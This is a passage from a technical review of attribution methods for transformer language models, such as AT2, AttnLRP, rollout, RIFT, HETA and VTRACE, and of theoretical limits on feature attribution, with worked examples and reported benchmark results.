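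Cohen-Wang and colleagues' own method, AT2, moves most of the cost into a single training phase. It gives every attention head a coefficient $\theta$ and scores a part of the text by the weighted sum

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\,\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to part $s$ while the model writes its answer. To learn the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples and ran 32 random removals on each, about 64,000 runs in total. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half as long as one run of the model.

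The tests of AT2 used Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-Mini and a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model. One measure was the drop in the answer's log-probability after removing the five highest-scoring parts of the input. The other was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random removals. AT2 beat gradients and plain average attention on both measures, and did about as well as fitting a separate formula for each example to the effects of many removals. Average attention did particularly poorly on Phi-3.5-Mini, so the choice of attention heads matters.

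Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove a part by blocking all attention to its positions in every layer. AT2 never traces what those positions contain, and only uses the attention to them to predict what happens when it is blocked. This could work even if the positions held mostly other tokens' content, so AT2's results don't necessarily show that positions in deep layers still stand for their own tokens.

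Mixing information across positions can affect attribution by removal. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) cites evidence that the representation at a full stop summarizes the preceding sentence. Blocking attention to the full stop also removes that summary, so it measures the importance of everything the position holds and can attribute the sentence's effect to the punctuation mark. Replacing the full stop with another token at the input instead measures the importance of the original token, because the position can still gather the summary.

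### Passing credit backwards

Backward methods score all tokens in a single backward pass. AttnLRP, which adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers, replaces softmax with a linear approximation around the actual attention scores, so a word can get credit for influencing those scores as well as for its content. Some of the credit goes to the approximation's constant term, so the tokens' scores may not add up to the output.

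Layer-wise Target Propagation adopts this treatment of softmax. It gives half the weight in each attention step to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys. Methods that freeze the attention weights, such as the gradients in ADAG, leave out the contribution that passes through the queries and keys.

Deep stacks can still cause a problem for some backward rules. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) proves that, under mild conditions, a long product of matrices without negative entries converges to rank one. Suppose every layer has two units and passes 60% of each unit's credit to the unit directly below and 40% to that unit's neighbour. After ten layers, credit from either output reaches the two inputs in almost equal halves, and each input's share differs between the two explanations by only $0.2^{10}$, or about 0.0000001. The explanation then hardly depends on which output it is supposed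 to explain. This rank collapse is in the explanation method and can happen even if the network keeps its outputs well apart. AttnLRP also passes on negative contributions, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) tests how useful AttnLRP is on realistic errors. Tan, Zhang and colleagues collected 926 failures of small Qwen3 models on benchmarks for instruction following, agent tasks, mathematics and programming. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have put the model back on track. They then attributed the difference between the two tokens' scores to the prompt, so anything that supports both tokens equally cancels out.

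Only about a fifth of the failures had a clear enough pair of tokens to be usable. In one, the prompt asked for a travel plan without commas, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote a comma anyway. The word "commas" in the instruction didn't count against the comma in this model, but it clearly did in a four-billion-parameter model. The researchers saw this kind of pattern in the token scores for most of the usable cases from three of the benchmarks. Prompts in the agent tasks averaged more than 12,000 tokens, so length alone didn't make the method useless.

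Checking for a sensible pattern tests whether an attribution is plausible. Tan and colleagues also masked the highest-scoring tokens, and masking about two was enough, on average, to stop the model from choosing the wrong token.

Many mathematical errors remained unexplained. In one, the model had to continue the decimal expansion of $1.0175^{20}$ after "1.4" and chose 0 instead of 1. Every digit in the problem affects the result, so ranking the digits would do little to show where the calculation went wrong. A shallow network that made the same mistake would pose the same difficulty.

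### One route or all of them

Rollout adds up all routes from a token to the answer. RIFT starts from the same averaged attention matrices but keeps only the best route. Jin and colleagues treat the network as an electrical circuit in which a connection of weight $c$ has resistance $1/c$. A route's resistance is the sum over its steps, and a token's score is one divided by the lowest resistance of any route to the answer:

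$$\text{RIFT}(s) = \left(\min_{\text{routes } s \to t}\; \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{1}{c_\ell}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $t$ is the position that produces the answer, and $c_\ell$ is the weight of the route's step through layer $\ell$. A search from the top layer down finds the best route for every token in a few milliseconds.

Rollout and RIFT can disagree even in a two-layer network. Suppose the answer position takes half its weight from one position, which takes half of its weight from token A. The answer's other half comes evenly from ten positions, each of which takes 60% of its weight from token B. Rollout ranks B higher, with a share of 30% to A's 25%. RIFT ranks A far higher, because the best route from A has a resistance of 2 + 2 = 4, while the best route from B has a resistance of 20 + 1.7 = 21.7.

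If layers only averaged their inputs with fixed weights, rollout would be right and B would matter more. Jin and colleagues first expected a measure that combines all routes to work best, but in exploratory tests the single best route predicted the effects of replacing tokens far better. They attribute this to early tokens having many more routes to the answer. With 28 layers, there are 28 routes to the answer from the token just before it, and about $3 \times 10^{27}$ from a token 100 positions back. Barbero and colleagues used this count in their work on over-squashing to set an upper bound on a token's influence. If all connections were equally strong, rollout's score would grow with roughly the 27th power of a token's distance from the answer, while RIFT's would be the same for every token.

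Jin and colleagues compared the methods on 576 prompts. In most, the model had to find an item in a list of artificial records such as "river: M", and in 128 it had to find a word in a Wikipedia paragraph. They chose the main comparisons before measuring any effects on these prompts. Across nine datasets, the correlation between a method's scores and the effects of replacing tokens was 0.52 to 0.68 for RIFT and 0.03 to 0.37 for rollout. On the Wikipedia questions, RIFT ranked the answer word first in 55 of 64 prompts for one model and 60 of 64 for the other. Rollout did so in at most 13 of 64 for either model.

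Much of RIFT's success comes from finding the right record. In the artificial tasks, a score that marked only the relevant records would have reached a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70. Among the remaining tokens, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33, though the effects there were also small and noisy. All answers were single tokens, and no prompt was longer than 307 tokens.

In 94% to 100% of the prompts, the best route from the token with the answer moved between positions only once. It stayed in that token's residual stream for several layers, then jumped to the answer position. This resembles the small transformers of Dong and colleagues, in which paths through a single head accounted for most of the performance. If information usually travels this way, deep mixing hinders attribution less than one would expect from the number of layers.

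However, the scoring rule also favours such routes. It adds a penalty of at most 2 for each layer where a route stays in place, but 20 for a jump with an attention weight of 0.1. A route with two such jumps therefore has about the same total penalty as a route with one jump with a weight of 0.05. The tasks mostly require copying, which may need only one jump. Jin and colleagues haven't tested whether the layer where the jump occurs affects the answer.

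How well rollout performs depends on the standard used to judge it. When Jin and colleagues used sensitivity to tiny changes as the standard, rollout did as well as RIFT or better on two of seven datasets. They tested only the usual version, with a residual weight of one half. Herasimchyk and colleagues' version, with measured weights, agreed much better with gradients, but nobody has compared it with RIFT in replacement tests.

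HETA combines rollout with two other measurements. For token $i$, its score is

$$M_i\,(0.5\,S_i + 0.5\,K_i)$$

The factor $M_i$ is the token's share in a rollout that also accounts for the lengths of the value vectors. $S_i$ measures curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes, and can reveal a token that the gradient misses. $K_i$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token. The method therefore includes a removal experiment for every token, and Pramanik and colleagues list running time and memory among its drawbacks.

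HETA was tested on models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. On the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, it scored 10.3 in a test where distracting sentences separated related words, while the next-best method scored 2.05 and rollout scored 0.41. But this was the gentler kind of removal test, which Huang and Chan noticed can favour methods that generally give inputs higher scores, so the size of HETA's lead is hard to interpret.

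Another of their tests joins an irrelevant story to a science passage and subtracts the story's share of the attribution from the passage's share. Under the published definition, the result can't exceed 1 because HETA's scores are never negative and the shares sum to one, but the published values for HETA are between 4.25 and 5.10.

HETA did less well in a comparison by other researchers. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, tested eight methods on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reasons about images in words. They ranked the image patches and words of each prompt, then removed or restored them in that order and tracked the probability of the model's original response. Only the ranking matters in this test, not the level of the scores. Averaged over six benchmarks, five of the methods scored as follows:

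| Method | Restoring top tokens (higher is better) | Removing top tokens (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| HETA | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Rollout | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| AttnLRP | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| VTRACE | 0.61 | 0.18 |

Information Flow Routes builds a graph of the connections between representations and keeps the most important ones for each prediction. It did better than rollout here but worse in the test by Jantsch and colleagues, so a ranking of methods on one model and task doesn't reliably hold for another.

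VTRACE is Yuan and colleagues' own method. It measures how well each token's contribution aligns with the total change that attention makes at a later position, and averages this over all layers. The result is a single matrix $W$ of direct contributions between tokens. VTRACE then adds up all indirect routes, including those through words the model has generated:

$$R = \gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \gamma^3 W^3 + \dots = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I$$

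where $\gamma$ sets how much longer routes count. Finally, it rescales the image scores according to how much the response suffers when the whole image or the whole text is masked.

Summing direct and indirect routes was important to VTRACE's performance. In a test of its components, removing the indirect routes lowered the restoration score from 0.61 to 0.47. In one example, the relevant patch, an officer's cap, ranked 164th of 176 patches by direct contribution, 51st by the best single route and 2nd by all routes together.

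This seems to contradict Jin and colleagues, but the tasks differ. Their models copied one token, which a single strong connection can do. A long chain of reasoning may mention the cap in several places, and each mention can affect the answer. VTRACE's routes also run from token to token, not from layer to layer, so extra depth doesn't multiply them as it does in rollout. However, averaging over layers loses the order of the layers. Some routes in the sum reach a position in layer 20 and leave it in layer 5, which is possible in the real model only through the generated words.

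### Tests that vary depth

Jin and colleagues varied the number of layers used to compute each attribution score, but not the depth of the model. In two 28-layer models, they computed scores from the first few layers or from all of them, then correlated the scores with each token's closeness to the answer. Rollout's correlation fell from 0.59 with two layers to −0.66 with all 28, which means it went from favouring tokens near the answer to favouring early ones. RIFT's correlation was still slightly positive, at 0.14, with all 28 layers.

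This shows that position bias grows, not that faithfulness declines. In these experiments, the measured effects of replacing tokens were almost unrelated to position. A score with a correlation of −0.66 with closeness could therefore still have a correlation of about 0.75 with the effects, while a score that depended only on position would have a correlation of 0. Attention flow, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities, depended almost entirely on position in the Qwen3 models.

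The bias also had causes other than depth. Even in a network with four layers, the electrical measure that combines all routes had a correlation of −0.89 with closeness when its connections came from attention weights, but only −0.16 when they came from the Jacobian of each layer. Jin and colleagues conclude that the bias depends on how widely each token spreads its weight, and that depth then multiplies the number of routes.

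Direct evidence is also missing for graph networks, although oversmoothing research started there. *Towards Training GNNs using Explanation Directed Message Passing* (2022) measures both faithfulness and oversmoothing, but it uses explanations during training to reduce oversmoothing and doesn't test whether more smoothing makes explanations worse. Such a test would also need a reliable measure of faithfulness. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) found pitfalls in the artificial data and metrics used to evaluate explanations of graph networks.

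Biccari and colleagues trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict age, and the models reached nearly the same accuracy. They would suit a direct test of whether replacing the top-ranked measurements changes the predictions less in deeper networks. A complete test would also measure mixing in each network, since the number of layers alone doesn't determine it.

### Features and conversation turns as units

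Another response to mixing is to explain the output with features instead of input tokens, as an attribution graph does. Features are directions in the representations that people can often describe, such as "text about cooking". To find them, a small network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each representation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The graph's nodes are the active features and the output. Each link estimates how much one node contributes to another, using a linear approximation of the layers between them. A feature in the middle of the network can combine information from many tokens without making the graph wrong, because the graph doesn't depend on each feature belonging to one word.

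Tan and colleagues built a simpler graph, whose nodes are the representations at each position and layer. In one failure, the model should have begun with an opening bracket but wrote "First", and the scores of the prompt tokens did not clearly explain the error. The graph showed that the bracket gained strongly in layer 16, but contributions from "First" in layers 18, 20 and 23 then outweighed it.

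Graphs over single tokens become very large in long conversations. Der and colleagues therefore average the representations over each turn (one message from the user or the model) and train the autoencoder on these averages. With 128 features in each of four layers, this reduces the number of possible nodes for a conversation of 250 tokens in ten turns from 128,000 to about 5,000. Mixing within a turn no longer matters for such an explanation, since the turn is its smallest unit, but information still moves between turns.

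One test on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct used instructions in 12 paragraphs and eight questions, each related to one paragraph. The related paragraph's share of the attribution was always higher than with a neutral question, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points, so most of the attribution didn't depend on the question. For a multiplication problem, for example, the share of the paragraph about mathematics rose from 6.2% to 7.0%.

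Der and colleagues also strengthened individual features and compared the effects on later features with the links in the graph. The agreement was substantial, but it was weaker for features of whole turns than for features of single tokens, and it declined as conversations grew from two to six turns. They suspect that longer texts involve more of the interactions that a linear approximation leaves out.

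### Limits that do not depend on depth

Some problems with attribution would remain in a network with one layer. If $f = x_1 x_2$ and both inputs equal 1, removing either input by setting it to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Each input therefore has an effect of 1, and the effects add up to 2 although the output is only 1. Gradient times input also gives 1 to each. SHAP and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give each 0.5, which adds up to the output but doesn't match the effect of removing one input. No pair of numbers can both add up to the output and match the effect of removing each input. Attention multiplies weights by values, so this conflict can arise in a single attention step.

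*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one input, every input gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

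The theorem concerns questions about small changes, such as whether raising an input would raise the output. It shows that for any behaviour near the given input and any score, some model has both. Someone who sees only the score therefore can't guarantee a better answer than guessing. If they recognize a rising function with probability $p$, they will mistake some falling function for a rising one with probability at least $p$.

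Complete attribution methods can give two models the same score even when a small change in the input affects their outputs in opposite ways. Suppose two models each have one input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. The first computes $f(x) = x$. The second rises linearly from 0 to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$, then falls linearly to 1 at $x = 1$. Both outputs change by 1 between the baseline and the input, so every complete method gives both models a score of 1. But a small increase in $x$ from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The gradient at $x = 1$ is 1 for the first model and −1 for the second, so it gives the correct direction for both. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients are always reliable for sufficiently small changes.

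The theorem has two conditions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline must include values outside the range of changes in question. Second, the possible models must include functions that behave as specified near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere, which ReLU networks of moderate size can represent. Depth plays no other part in the theorem. Words don't vary continuously, but Bilodeau and colleagues say a similar proof works for inputs with enough distinct values.

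The result is about the worst case, so trained models could be easier to explain. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several datasets and tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing on both questions. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but on images all the methods were close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on many changed inputs, which is effectively the same as removal.

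Strongly correlated inputs also limit attribution. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose two columns of a table are always equal, and one trained model uses only the first while another uses only the second. Their predictions are identical, but a faithful ranking puts the first column higher for one model and the second higher for the other. A stable ranking, which stays the same for both models, is wrong about one of them unless it is incomplete and leaves the two columns unordered. Averaging the scores over many trained models makes the columns tie, but the tie describes the data better than it describes any single model.
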